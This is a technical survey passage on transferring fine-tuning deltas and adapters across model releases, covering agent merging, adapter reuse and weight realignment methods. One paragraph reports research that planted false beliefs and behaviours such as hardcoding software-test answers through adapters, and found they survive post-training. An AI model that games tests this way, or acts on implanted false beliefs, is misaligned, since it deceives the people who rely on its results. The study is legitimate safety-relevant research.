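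Changes that don't overlap in one layer can also interact later, because the network isn't linear. In the loss approximation from the previous section, adding A and B, each written as a vector of weight changes, produces a cross term A · HB, which can be large even when A · B is zero. The test scores are therefore better evidence than the cosine that the skill can be separated.

### When added reasoning breaks tool calls

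Coding agents provide a practical example of interference. *CRANE* (Zhu, Pavuluri and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs of Qwen3 models that Alibaba post-trained in different ways. The Instruct version gives short answers and calls tools reliably. The Thinking version reasons at length before acting and is better at planning, but it makes a worse coding agent. On Roo-Eval, a set of 195 programming exercises solved with an editor's tools, the Thinking model in the smaller pair solved 34.9% at the first attempt, compared with 46.7% for Instruct, and produced about 2.7 times as much text.

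In one exercise, the Instruct model edited the code without reading the tests and then repeated the same kinds of failed call until time ran out. The Thinking model wrote almost 100,000 characters of reasoning and submitted a malformed edit. The researchers wanted the planning without the excess text or the broken calls, so they treated

δ = θ(Thinking) − θ(Instruct)

as a list of possible edits to the Instruct model. Adding all of it with a coefficient of 1 would simply recreate the Thinking model. A smaller coefficient applies the useful and harmful parts equally, including changes that affect the markers and punctuation by which the software recognises a tool call.

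Their method selects from δ in three stages:

1. Discard the smaller half of the entries and double the rest, to keep the total size about the same.
2. Measure which of the entries should improve both reasoning and tool use, and use the results to set a separate strength for each block of weights.
3. Reduce the parts of the edit that would change the model's behaviour at formatting tokens.

The second stage uses the same first-order estimate that helps explain transfer between checkpoints. For each weight j, the researchers computed

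score(j) = −g(j) × δ(j)

where g is the gradient of the loss. They did this with one loss based on the Thinking model's reasoning and another based on the Instruct model's tool use. They kept the lower of the two scores, or zero if it was negative, and added up the results within each block. An edit that helps reasoning but harms tool use therefore contributes nothing to the block's strength.

For the third stage, they ran the Instruct model on examples of correctly formatted output and recorded each layer's inputs h near tool-call markers, brackets and similar tokens. An edit E changes the layer's output by Eh, so they wanted Eh close to zero for these inputs. They found the directions in which the inputs were strongest, removed almost all of the edit along them, and left it mostly unchanged along directions in which the inputs were weak.

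The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on the first attempt. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software issues from GitHub, and Terminal-Bench v2 has 89 long command-line tasks. "Task arithmetic" is a standard merge without the selection.

| Model | Roo-Eval | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30B Instruct | 46.7 | 21.6 | 5.4 |
| 30B Thinking | 34.9 | 9.4 | 5.8 |
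| 30B task arithmetic | 47.2 | 21.8 | 5.4 |
| 30B CRANE without stage 3 | 51.3 | 18.8 | 5.4 |
| 30B CRANE | 66.2 | 24.4 | 7.6 |
| 80B Instruct | 72.8 | 33.6 | 13.5 |
| 80B Thinking | 35.4 | 25.0 | 6.7 |
| 80B task arithmetic | 78.5 | 33.8 | 13.0 |
| 80B CRANE without stage 3 | 77.9 | 35.0 | 12.8 |
| 80B CRANE | 81.5 | 36.0 | 14.8 |

In the 30-billion-parameter model, adding the third stage cut the number of Roo-Eval exercises in which chat and tool-call markers leaked into the wrong places from 118 to 3, out of 195. On Terminal-Bench, it cut leaks from 207 to 1.3 per thousand calls. Even without the third stage, the model solved more Roo-Eval exercises than plain Instruct did. On SWE-bench, however, it solved 94 issues while Instruct solved 108, so its improved planning didn't make up for the unreliable format there.

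The 19.5-point gain on Roo-Eval probably overstates the method's benefit, because the researchers chose its settings on that benchmark. The other two benchmarks are a fairer guide, and the same settings gave gains of 1.3 to 2.8 points on them. The larger model also improved on Roo-Eval with plain task arithmetic, so the selection added only three more points.

The edit took only 0.4 GPU-hours for the smaller model. Zhu, Pavuluri and colleagues also trained adapters on about 800 successful agent steps, which took 7.7 to 10.1 GPU-hours each. With three attempts per exercise, the best adapter-trained model solved 124 exercises, Instruct solved 125, and CRANE solved 162. A larger training set might have improved the adapters' results.

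Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *M2A*, found another form of damage. They trained a coding agent from Qwen3-8B-Base and merged it with a reasoning model from the same base. With a plain merge, the agent reasoned for longer but called tools less often, and it solved fewer tasks. They then removed the parts of the reasoning difference that affected the points where the agent switches between thinking and acting. If Q lists the directions of the agent's internal inputs at those points, the corrected change is

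ΔW(I − QQᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying this by any of the protected inputs gives zero, so the added change has no effect on them in that layer. Together with separate strengths for each layer, the correction raised the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified from 44.0% to 51.2%, averaged over three runs.

In both studies, the researchers added reasoning to a model that was already an agent. Adding agent training to a model without it would pose the reverse problem, because the weight difference would contain the tool format and the new base might disrupt it. Both methods also need examples from a working agent to determine what to protect. A new base without agent training couldn't supply them, but the old agent might.

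### Agents that share a base

Weight differences from several agents can also work together. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* combines a coding agent, a tool-using agent and an agent for very long inputs, all trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning. It reports that training changed only 3.2% of the coding agent's weights by more than 0.00001, compared with 46.2% for the tool-using agent and 54.3% for the long-input agent.

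*Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* reports that adding to the base model only the weight changes that one of three agents alone had made improved performance in that agent's speciality and barely affected the others. Ordinary averaging would divide changes made by only one agent by three, so the paper proposes averaging only the weights that more than one agent changed. It also cites an industrial precedent in UI-TARS2, a computer-use agent whose developers trained specialists separately by reinforcement learning and merged them into one model.

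Sparse changes are less likely to interfere with each other when each agent's training alters a different part of the same model. Sparsity helps less when the changes are moved to a new release, because further pretraining probably changes nearly every weight, including those the agent relies on.

### No measured transfer to a newer release

In all these agent experiments, the donor and recipient came from the same base. No published study appears to have added the weight difference from a long-horizon coding, search or computer-use agent to a newer base and measured the result. Cao and colleagues moved function calling from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, but their tests mostly involved short interactions. Lin and colleagues showed that transfer between distant bases can fail badly, but they tested maths.

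The nearest controlled evidence on a changed recipient also concerns maths. Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning*, moved reinforcement learning from text models into models that also process images. They separated the distance between donor R and recipient V into two parts, using the donor's checkpoint B from just before reinforcement learning:

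R − V = (B − V) + (R − B)

The first part existed before the reinforcement learning, and the second is the change that training made. They split each matrix in the second part into independent directions, kept only the strongest one and scaled it up to the size of the original change. They rebuilt the donor from this one direction per matrix and moved the recipient 5% of the way towards it.

The recipient Qwen3-VL-8B scored 75.0% unmodified on MathVista, a test of maths with images. It scored 76.7% with the full weight change, 81.0% with only the strongest direction, 78.3% with 16 directions, and about 74% with random directions of the same size. Across three recipients and five tests, transferring selected directions beat transferring the full change in 12 of 15 cases. Much of what reinforcement learning changes may therefore be useful only in the original model, and leaving it out could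 improve a transfer.

*Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging* finds that the useful part of a reinforcement learning update lies mostly in directions already prominent in the base model's weights. Keeping only that part preserved over 99% of the performance gained in post-training, and it improved an agentic coding model's scores on six of seven open benchmarks. If this holds generally, an agent's update might transfer only to the extent that the new base keeps the old base's main directions. That would be a reason to expect transfer to be easier after a refresh of the base than after a larger change, but nobody has tested this with agents.

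Hobbyists have already tried such transfers. nlpguy's *Qwen3.8-27B-Fimi-4* combines models whose names refer to Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8 with others, using the agent-merging method and Qwen3.5-27B as the common base. If those names are accurate, subtracting Qwen3.5's weights from theirs would capture Alibaba's changes between releases along with the fine-tuning. The model page gives no test results.

FriendliAI's *Merge recipe* is closer to a proper transfer. Its creator subtracted the weights of Qwen3.5-27B from those of a version fine-tuned for engineering and coding, then added 0.15 times the difference to a model based on Qwen3.6-27B. In a sample of weight matrices, the two Qwen releases had a cosine similarity of 0.948, which the creator took as a sign that the transfer could work. The typical change between releases was 32% of the size of the weights, more than 11 times the 2.8% change from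 the coding fine-tune.

For two sets of weights of equal size, the similarity of 0.948 follows from the same 32% change, because √(2 − 2 × 0.948) is about 0.32. It therefore doesn't show that the new base can use the old training. The creator used 13 prompts to check that the merged model could hold a conversation, solve a few puzzles and write short programs, but ran no benchmarks. The other ingredients in the merge could also account for these abilities. The model card suggests setting the 0.15 to zero if the model behaves oddly. Running the model with each setting on a coding-agent benchmark would show whether the old coding difference had any effect.

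## Reusing low-rank adapters after a base model is updated

A company can serve thousands of customers from one copy of a base model by loading a different low-rank adapter for each. When it updates the base model, all of those adapters run on different weights from the ones they were trained with. *ReLoRA* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that retraining 2,000 adapters at four hours each would take 8,000 GPU-hours per update. Sometimes retraining is impossible because privacy rules kept the company from storing the training data.

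The same problem arises on phones, on a smaller scale. In *Heirloom*, a rank-16 adapter for the phone-sized model Qwen3-1.7B has 17.4 million parameters and takes up 35 MB, about 1% of the base model's size, so one phone can store many of them. The easiest fix is to attach the old adapters to the new base unchanged, which is probably also what someone with a downloaded agent adapter would try first.

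### Apple's rule for its on-device model

Apple ships a language model with its operating systems, and in 2025 it began letting app developers train adapters for the model. Each adapter takes up about 160 MB, and many apps can share one base model. According to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), the developer framework for these adapters also supports tool calling.

Apple did not let developers reuse an adapter across model versions. Each release of its training toolkit contains the model files for a particular range of operating system versions, and Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* page says that "you must train an adapter for each version of the toolkit". It also warns of "steep requirements to train (and re-train for OS updates)". The toolkit's second beta introduced a new base model and support for tool-calling examples in the training data.

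The page now opens with a note that version 26.0.0 is the last release and doesn't work with version 27 or later of the operating systems. In *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer asked about a replacement and was told that Apple no longer supports adapters as of version 27. A reply in another thread, *Download link broken for Foundation Models Adaptor Training Toolkit*, points developers to a different framework, Core AI.

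Apple can enforce such a rule because its own software loads the adapters. Apple doesn't publish figures on how an old adapter performs on a newer model, so the rule isn't evidence that reuse fails. Anyone can attach an old adapter to a newer open-weight model and test it.

### PortLLM: attach the old adapter unchanged

Khan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PORTLLM*, fine-tuned adapters on an original base model, updated the base, and added the old adapters to the updated base with a coefficient of 1. Their main model was Mistral-7B, which they updated by training it further on OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and worked answers.

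The table shows accuracy in percent. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. In SST-2, the task is to tell whether a film review is positive, in RTE whether one sentence follows from another, and in WinoGrande which of two words fits a gap.

| Model | BoolQ | SST-2 | RTE | WinoGrande | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old base + old adapter | 91.0 | 96.0 | 87.7 | 86.0 | 34.0 |
| Updated base, no adapter | 87.5 | 82.9 | 75.1 | 75.1 | 15.2 |
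| Updated base + old adapter | 90.2 | 96.1 | 89.2 | 85.0 | 41.3 |
| Updated base + new adapter | 90.7 | 96.2 | 89.9 | 86.1 | 35.0 |

On the first four tests, the old adapter recovered 87% to 99% of the gain from a new adapter. On GSM8K, the old adapter scored 41.3% on the updated base, compared with 35.0% for a new adapter on the same base and 34.0% for the old adapter on the old base. Khan and colleagues suggest that an old adapter can build on an update that itself helps with the task. That would explain why the old adapter did better on the updated base than on the old one, but not why it beat the new adapter.

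The results were similar with three other update datasets and with Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. Attaching the adapter took about 30 seconds of GPU time, while training a new one for SST-2 took 41 GPU-hours.

The theoretical argument is much weaker than the results. Write D for the old adapter's weight change and D′ for the change that a new adapter would make. Then

new base + D′ = (new base + D) + (D′ − D)

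and reuse is safe if the last term, the error, is small. The researchers measured it with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. For BoolQ the error had a norm of 0.21 and the first bracket 16.80, about 80 times as much, so they call the error negligible.

But the first bracket contains the whole base model, and any adapter is tiny next to that. By the same reasoning, the new adapter itself would be negligible, yet leaving it out would lower the SST-2 score by 13 points. The error has to be small compared with D′, and the published comparison doesn't include the size of D′. Two unrelated adapters with a norm of 0.15 each would also differ by about 0.21, since √(0.15² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.21.

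The updates were also mild. For most tests, Khan and colleagues made the "new" base by training a rank-64 adapter on the old one and merging it in, which limited how much the update could change. In one test, the update changed all the weights, and the old adapters still performed well, scoring 90.6% on RTE and 41.2% on GSM8K. But that update used the same instruction data, and a developer's next release usually involves far more.

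### ReLoRA: search for better coefficients, then retrain

Xu and colleagues were less optimistic. They trained an adapter for MMLU on Llama 3.1 8B, then further trained the base on biomedical papers, Amazon reviews, computer science papers and news, in that order, for 6,000 steps each. After each stage, they attached the old adapter to the updated base. The combination always scored higher than the updated base alone but lower than the original base with the adapter.

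The smallest loss came after the news stage, even though the base had been changing for the longest by then. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because news is closer to the text Llama was first trained on. Results from Lin and colleagues' OLMo checkpoints also show that the kind of new data can matter more than the number of training steps.

The base model without an adapter is easy to beat here. In Xu and colleagues' main tests, plain Llama 3.1 8B scored 4.6% on 20News, which requires sorting messages into 20 topics, and 26.2% on MMLU, which is about what guessing would give. Cao and colleagues measured 66.0% on MMLU for the same model. Much of an adapter's gain may therefore come from getting the model to answer in a usable format.

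To improve on plain reuse, the researchers build a starting adapter from two ingredients:

starting adapter = α × (base update, compressed to the adapter's rank) + β × (old adapter)

They then attach it to the already updated base, which changes how to read their results. In the two-weight example from the first section, the update changes the first weight from 2.0 to 2.2, and fine-tuning adds 0.5. Plain reuse means α = 0 and β = 1, which gives 2.2 + 0.5 = 2.7. Setting both coefficients to 1 adds the update a second time, which gives 2.2 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 2.9 if all of the update survives the compression.

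After an update on OpenOrca, the researchers compared that second setting with tuned coefficients:

| Test | α = 1, β = 1 | Tuned coefficients | Accuracy when tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20News | 35.6% | α = 0.6, β = 1.9 | 77.2% |
| MMLU | 52.4% | α = 0.3, β = 1.8 | 73.4% |

Xu and colleagues present the fixed setting as naive fusion, but by their own formulas, its 35.6% is not the score for reattaching an old adapter. They don't report results for this update with α = 0 and β = 1, or with α kept at zero and only β increased.

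Most of the benefit may come from increasing β. In the main experiments, the best β was always between 1.4 and 1.9, while the best α was only 0.1 or 0.2 for SST-2 and the news classification test AGNews. α also seems poorly determined. For MMLU after the same OpenOrca update, the chosen α was 0.3 in the preliminary search and 0.7 in the later one.

The later search uses Bayesian optimisation. The program tries a pair of coefficients on 512 held-out examples, fits a statistical model that predicts the loss for untried pairs, and next tries the pair with the largest expected improvement. This takes 20 trials, compared with 100 for a grid of ten values per coefficient.

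The starting adapter then goes through two stages of retraining. In the first, the researchers add a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

loss = task loss + (λ/2) × (squared change in A + squared change in B)

where A and B are the adapter's two thin matrices. In the second stage they cut λ from 0.001 to 0.0001 and gradually lower the learning rate, so the adapter can move more freely. On MMLU this schedule reached the target accuracy in 625 steps, compared with 847 without any penalty. Final accuracy barely changed.

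The headline saving is 8.9-fold. It comes from one task, MNLI, another test of whether one sentence follows from another, where ReLoRA reached 91% accuracy in 28,802 seconds and a new adapter needed 255,328. The second figure is about 4,255 minutes, yet the paper elsewhere gives 2,791 minutes for the entire process of training that adapter from scratch. The totals over six tasks, with the search included, are a better guide:

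| Method | Total time (minutes) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| New adapter from scratch | 12,628 | 88.8% |
| Old adapter attached, then retrained | 6,671 | 89.2% |
| ReLoRA | 5,437 | 89.9% |

That is a 2.3-fold saving, and more than four fifths of it comes from starting with the old adapter. All of this retraining needs the original task data, as does Lin and colleagues' repeated fine-tuning.

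### Trans-PEFT: prepare the adapter before the update

*Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* is the most relevant of these studies to reusing adapters across releases because it uses real model releases. The researchers moved adapters from Qwen2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B and from InternLM2-7B to InternLM2.5-7B. They describe these updates as continual pretraining without a change of architecture.

To see what the updates had changed, they first fine-tuned both versions of each model on the same maths data and compared activity inside the layers. Attention, the part of a layer that relates tokens to each other, behaved much the same in the old and new versions, but the feed-forward networks, which earlier research links to stored knowledge, behaved quite differently. An adapter that relies on where particular knowledge is stored would therefore fail when the developer's training moves that knowledge.

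Their method, Trans-PEFT, makes that knowledge unreliable while the adapter is still in training on the old base. At each pass, the program does one of two things at random:

- It sets some of the internal values of the feed-forward networks to zero.
- It drops the whole output of some feed-forward networks.

Training must still reduce the loss, which should make the adapter rely more on attention. In the commonsense tests, dropping each network's output with a probability of 0.2 worked best, and higher rates hindered learning. The method adds no training overhead, and after the update the user attaches the adapter as usual.

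| Test | Old base, ordinary adapter | New base, same adapter | New base, Trans-PEFT adapter | New base, new adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, commonsense (average of 8) | 84.1 | 69.1 | 84.3 | 85.1 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 81.0 | 40.0 | 84.6 | 84.9 |
| Qwen, MATH | 44.1 | 32.1 | 47.7 | 49.3 |
| Qwen, HumanEval | 62.8 | 75.6 | 79.3 | 75.0 |
| InternLM, GSM8K | 74.4 | 39.5 | 77.6 | 79.6 |
| InternLM, HumanEval | 47.6 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 |

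Plain reuse halved the maths score on Qwen but matched a new adapter on programming. The Trans-PEFT adapter, which had never been trained on the new base, scored within about two points of a new adapter in every comparison and slightly higher on programming.

The table omits each new base's score without an adapter. Qwen2.5 and InternLM2.5 are better at programming than their predecessors, so the old adapter may have contributed little to the 75.6% and 59.8%. The same doubt applies to Trans-PEFT, because an adapter that learned to interfere less with the new base would also score well.

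Plain reuse probably lowered scores partly by disrupting the format of the answers. The ordinary Qwen adapter fell from 73.1% to 18.1% on BoolQ, far below the 50% expected from guessing yes or no, so most responses must have been unreadable to the scorer or systematically wrong. Its scores on two sets of school science questions rose after the update. Trans-PEFT raised the BoolQ score to 63.3%, nine points below that of a new adapter.

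The paper includes a theorem that limits how much the loss can change after an update. The limit is the sum of three terms: how far the feed-forward weights moved, the distance between the old adapter and the ideal new one, and a term for the random masking and dropping. Trans-PEFT can't affect the first term and makes the third larger, so it can lower the limit only by shrinking the second. The theorem doesn't prove that it does, so the evidence for the method comes from the experiments.

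The researchers say Trans-PEFT isn't suited to a model that the developer has pretrained again from scratch, as happened between Llama 2 and Llama 3. Moving to a different family, such as from Llama to Qwen, would require converting the adapter first. Trans-PEFT also doesn't help with adapters that have already been trained, but someone training a new agent adapter could use it to prepare for later releases with no added overhead.

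### Adapters moved across post-training

Post-training, which turns a pretrained base model into an assistant, also changes the model. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, tested whether an adapter trained before post-training still works afterwards. They trained adapters on base models using invented documents that describe a false fact or an odd behaviour, such as hardcoding the answers to software tests. They then added each adapter to the post-trained version of the same model.

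The beliefs transferred fully. On a scale of 0 to 100, Qwen3-14B's belief that the invented companies and people were real rose from 25 to 98 with the transferred adapter, and to 95 with direct training of the post-trained model. Behaviour transferred less well to Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.3 70B, where the transfer gave 80% and 32% of the gain from direct training, averaged over four behaviours. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 284-billion-weight model that had been through large-scale reinforcement learning, the transferred adapter produced the one behaviour tested about as strongly as direct training did.

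Nutter and colleagues tested tool calling only to check that the adapters hadn't broken it. The average score across knowledge, instruction-following and tool-calling tests fell by three points on Qwen and six on Llama. These adapters added no agent skills, so the study is mainly evidence that heavy post-training by the developer doesn't necessarily cancel the effect of an older adapter.

### Why the results disagree

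The size and kind of update probably explain most of the disagreement. Khan and colleagues and Xu and colleagues mostly simulated updates with small additional training runs, and old adapters stayed useful. The Qwen and InternLM updates were real releases with much larger changes, and reusing old adapters unchanged sometimes did serious harm.

The effect also depends on the task, but no one can yet predict how. GSM8K scores improved with an old adapter on updated Mistral but collapsed on Qwen2.5. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, old maths training did the most harm to checkpoints that had since learned a lot of maths, and Qwen2.5's GSM8K result fits that pattern. Its programming result does not, because the newer Qwen had also improved at programming, yet the old adapter caused no visible damage.

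Xu and colleagues found that old adapters worked best when scaled by a coefficient of 1.4 to 1.9. For Qwen2.5, where the old adapter was harmful, a coefficient below 1 might work better. Nobody seems to have tested this, although the coefficient is the easiest thing to test and Qwen2.5 is where the result would be most informative. The published scores all use a coefficient of 1, so it's unclear how much of the drop from 81.0% to 40.0% a few minutes of tuning would have prevented.

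Most of these tests ask for a single label or a short answer, such as positive or negative, true or false, or one of 20 topics. GSM8K and the programming tests require longer output, but no tool calls. If reusing an adapter raised an agent's chance of a fatal mistake from 1% to 3% per step, accuracy on a single-answer test would fall by two points, but the share of 50-step tasks finished without such a mistake would fall from 61% to 22%.

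## Realigning weight differences for separately trained models and models of other sizes

A developer may pretrain its next model from scratch, or release one design in several sizes. Adding an old weight difference to such a model usually fails, because the matrices differ in size or similar features sit in different units. Researchers have therefore tried to match the corresponding parts of the two models and rearrange the weight difference before adding it. In image classification, the best of the three methods below recovers about half of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning. The results for language models are weaker, and none of these researchers tested an agent.

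### Why plain addition changes the wrong response

Take a network with one input x, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies x by its input weight and passes the result on if it is positive, or passes on zero if it isn't (a rectified activation). With input weights (1, −1) and output weights (2, 3), the network computes

output = 2 × max(0, x) + 3 × max(0, −x)

The left unit responds to positive inputs and the right one to negative inputs. If fine-tuning adds (1, 0) to the output weights, the response to x = 1 rises from 2 to 3, and the response to x = −1 stays at 3.

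Now take a recipient that has the same two units in the opposite order, with input weights (−1, 1) and output weights (3, 2). It computes exactly the same function as the original donor, but the same addition does something else to it:

| Network | Output weights | Output for x = 1 | Output for x = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor before fine-tuning | (2, 3) | 2 | 3 |
| Donor after fine-tuning | (3, 3) | 3 | 3 |
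| Recipient | (3, 2) | 2 | 3 |
| Recipient + (1, 0) | (4, 2) | 2 | 4 |
| Recipient + (0, 1) | (3, 3) | 3 | 3 |

Adding the difference directly leaves the response to x = 1 unchanged and raises the wrong response. Swapping the difference's two entries before adding it gives the intended result.

Larger networks have the same freedom, called permutation symmetry. If P is a matrix that reorders a layer's units, W the layer's weights and b its constant terms, then the changes

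W′ = PW, b′ = Pb, W′(next layer) = W(next layer)Pᵀ

leave the network's output as it was. A layer of ten units has about 3.6 million possible orders, and which one a model ends up with depends on the random numbers it started from. Two models trained further from one checkpoint probably keep most of its order, which would help to explain why plain addition works between close relatives.

Separately trained models differ in more than the order of their units, though. They learn somewhat different features, and a feature that sits in one unit of the donor may be spread over several units of the recipient, so any match between the models is approximate.

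### Re-basin: put the units in the recipient's order

*Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues, 2025) introduces TransFusion, which reorders the weight difference without using any data. TransFusion builds on Git Re-Basin, a 2023 method that aims to move one model into the region of low loss, or basin, around another. It does this by picking the order of units that makes the donor's weights most similar to the recipient's. Solving for all layers at once is impractical, so Git Re-Basin adjusts one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, until nothing changes. *BUMP* (2026) notes that Git Re-Basin's original demonstration worked only for networks with layer normalisation that were 16 to 32 times wider than usual.

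Transformers, the networks behind current language models, add two complications. Their attention layers divide units into groups called heads, each of which works out separately how tokens relate to one another. A reordering that mixes units from different heads breaks the layer. Each block's output is also added to its input, so the two must be in the same order. TransFusion deals with both:

1. Compare every donor head with every recipient head in the same layer, using the singular values of their weight matrices. These measure how strongly a matrix acts in each of its independent directions, and they don't depend on the order of the units. Pair the heads so that the total distance is smallest.
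2. Within each pair of heads, reorder the units to make the weights as similar as possible. Do the same for the feed-forward layers.
3. Add a reordering to the path that carries each block's input forward, so that both parts of the sum agree.
4. Apply the resulting reordering π to the weight difference and add it: θ(new) = θ(recipient) + λπ(Δ).

With step 3, the reordered donor still computes its original function. But the recipient's own paths have no such reordering, so an order that changes from layer to layer can fit the recipient only roughly.

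The main test used two CLIP ViT-B/16 image models. The donor was trained on one image collection, CommonPool, and the recipient on another, DataComp. The table shows accuracy in percent, with a scaling coefficient of 1.

| Model | Satellite images | Textures | Traffic signs | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient, untouched | 49.0 | 47.5 | 43.4 | 46.0 |
| + difference, plain addition | 41.4 | 47.4 | 38.0 | 24.0 |
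| + difference, Git Re-Basin | 50.0 | 46.6 | 44.2 | 46.8 |
| + difference, TransFusion | 54.0 | 47.7 | 44.5 | 49.6 |

TransFusion's main benefit is that it avoids damaging the recipient model. Plain addition lowered the recipient's score on a set of unrelated images by up to 16 points, while TransFusion lowered it by at most half a point. But TransFusion improves the recipient only slightly on the tasks the donor was fine-tuned for. Rinaldi and colleagues give no score for fine-tuning the recipient directly, though the fine-tuned donor scored well above 95% on three of the four tasks. In two later papers that report this score, TransFusion achieved only about 4% and 5% of the gain from direct fine-tuning.

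Four other tests covered text classification, using CLIP's text encoder. TransFusion raised the recipient's scores by 2.5 to 6.5 points, but none exceeded 62%. The recipient had to use a classifier trained for the donor, and that mismatch may partly explain the low scores.

Reordering alone may be too limited for transformers. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) also allowed rotations and other invertible changes, and found straight low-loss paths between independently trained image transformers and between GPT-2 models. They connected whole models and did not use the method to transfer fine-tuning.

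### Theseus: match the effect on activations

*Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, February 2026) introduces Theseus, a method from the group that developed TransFusion. Theseus can rotate features as well as reorder them, and it works between models of different widths. It compares activations rather than weights, using the numbers that enter and leave each layer when both models process the same inputs.

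Let H(in) and H(out) hold a layer's input and output activations, with one row per token. A weight difference Δ changes the layer's output by H(in)Δᵀ. Theseus describes the effect of this change by the table

G = H(in) Δᵀ H(out)ᵀ

The table has one row and one column per token, and each entry compares the change at one token with the original output at another. Its size doesn't depend on the model's width, so the donor's and recipient's tables can be compared directly. The aim is to find a new weight difference that gives the recipient nearly the same table as the donor.

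Many differences would fit equally well, so Theseus restricts the choice with orthogonal Procrustes alignment. This finds the rotation or reflection that brings one set of points as close as possible to another. For donor A and recipient B, the procedure is:

1. Run both base models on the calibration inputs and record the activations H(A) and H(B) on each side of every layer.
2. Compute C = H(A)ᵀH(B) and split it into C = UΣVᵀ by singular value decomposition.
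3. Set T = UVᵀ. This makes H(A)T as close to H(B) as it can be without stretching anything.
4. With one such map for the layer's inputs and another for its outputs, compute Δ(B) = T(out)ᵀ Δ(A) T(in) and add it to the recipient.

(Rinaldi and colleagues print the last formula with the transposes on the other matrices, which doesn't fit the dimensions they define.)

In the two-unit network, the inputs 1 and −1 produce hidden activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the donor, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) in the recipient. The matrix T that maps the donor's activations to the recipient's therefore swaps the two units. Multiplying the difference (1, 0) by T gives (0, 1), which is the correct repair. For models of different widths, T is rectangular, with one row per donor unit and one column per recipient unit.

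With 32 images, the recipient's average accuracy rose from 58.8% to 64.6% when stretching was forbidden, but fell to 42.4% when it was allowed. However, a rotation, unlike a swap, isn't an exact symmetry of a rectified layer. For example, rotating the activations (1, 1) by 90 degrees gives (−1, 1), and the rectifier would then set the −1 to zero.

The main tests covered eight image classification tasks. The table shows average accuracy in percent. Where the donor was narrower, naive addition filled the gaps in its weight difference with zeros.

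| How the recipient differs from the donor | Untouched | Naive addition | Theseus | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other pretraining data | 60.3 | 60.6 | 75.5 | 92.3 |
| Other pretraining data, wider | 58.8 | 58.5 | 69.5 | 90.4 |
| Wider and deeper | 73.6 | not given | 80.2 | 94.6 |

Theseus recovered 47% of the gain from full fine-tuning in the top row, using 20 calibration images per class. It recovered 34% in the middle row with 1,600 images in total, and 32% in the last row with 320. For the deeper recipient, the researchers first expanded the donor from 12 blocks to 24 by inserting averages of neighbouring blocks. This crude expansion cut the fine-tuned donor's own accuracy from 93.2% to 17.9%, but the expanded weight difference still improved the recipient.

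These scores also depend on a search for the best scaling coefficient on validation data. Naive addition probably looks harmless in the table because the search can return a coefficient close to zero.

GradFix, a simpler method from the same group, does nearly as well when the two models have the same shape. It doesn't realign the weight difference, but discards the entries that conflict with the recipient's own gradient. These are the positive terms of g(new) · Δ, in the notation used earlier for nearby checkpoints. GradFix averaged 73.7% in the setting of the top row, less than two points below Theseus. These gains may therefore depend more on information about the recipient and the task than on a precise match between the two models.

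In the language experiments, the researchers moved fine-tuning from T5-3B, a text model with about 3 billion weights, to the smaller T5-Large. They did this only for the encoder, the part that reads the text, and trained a new classifier on top of it. Across five tests, mostly of whether one sentence follows from another, the average score rose from 81.9% to 85.8%, compared with 87.9% for full fine-tuning.

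Only one test required the model to write text. It transferred fine-tuning on news summarization from Flan-T5 to T5-v1.1 and measured how much the resulting summaries overlapped with human-written ones. The score rose from 0.105 to 0.144 at best, while full fine-tuning reached 0.282. The transfer recovered at most 22% of the gain from full fine-tuning, much less than in the classification tests.

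### BiCo: align inputs by activations and outputs by gradients

Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, changed one part of this procedure and got much better results on images. Their method, BiCo, starts from how training produces a weight difference. In plain gradient descent, each step changes a layer's weights by −ηgᵀx, where x is the layer's input, η the learning rate and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Over the whole training run,

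Δ = −Σ η gᵀx

One side of the difference is therefore made of inputs and the other of gradients. Theseus aligns the output side by comparing output activations. BiCo compares gradients there, because those are what the difference contains:

1. Run both base models on a few labelled examples, forwards to get each layer's inputs and backwards to get the gradients at its outputs.
2. Find the Procrustes map R(in) between the two sets of inputs.
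3. Find the Procrustes map R(out) between the two sets of gradients.
4. Compute Δ(B) = R(out)ᵀ Δ(A) R(in) and add it with a coefficient of 1.

When the depths differ, BiCo pairs each recipient layer with the donor layer at the same relative depth. The sum is exact only for plain gradient descent, but the researchers fine-tuned with AdamW. They also measured x and g only once, before fine-tuning, so the formula is better read as a motivation for the method than as a proof that it works.

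The next table repeats the three image settings with 100 labelled images per task, again as average accuracy in percent.

| How the recipient differs from the donor | Untouched | Naive addition | Theseus | BiCo | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other pretraining data | 62.2 | 54.2 | 69.0 | 79.7 | 92.9 |
| Other pretraining data, wider | 57.7 | 53.8 | 61.5 | 76.5 | 92.9 |
| Wider and deeper | 73.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 83.2 | 94.7 |

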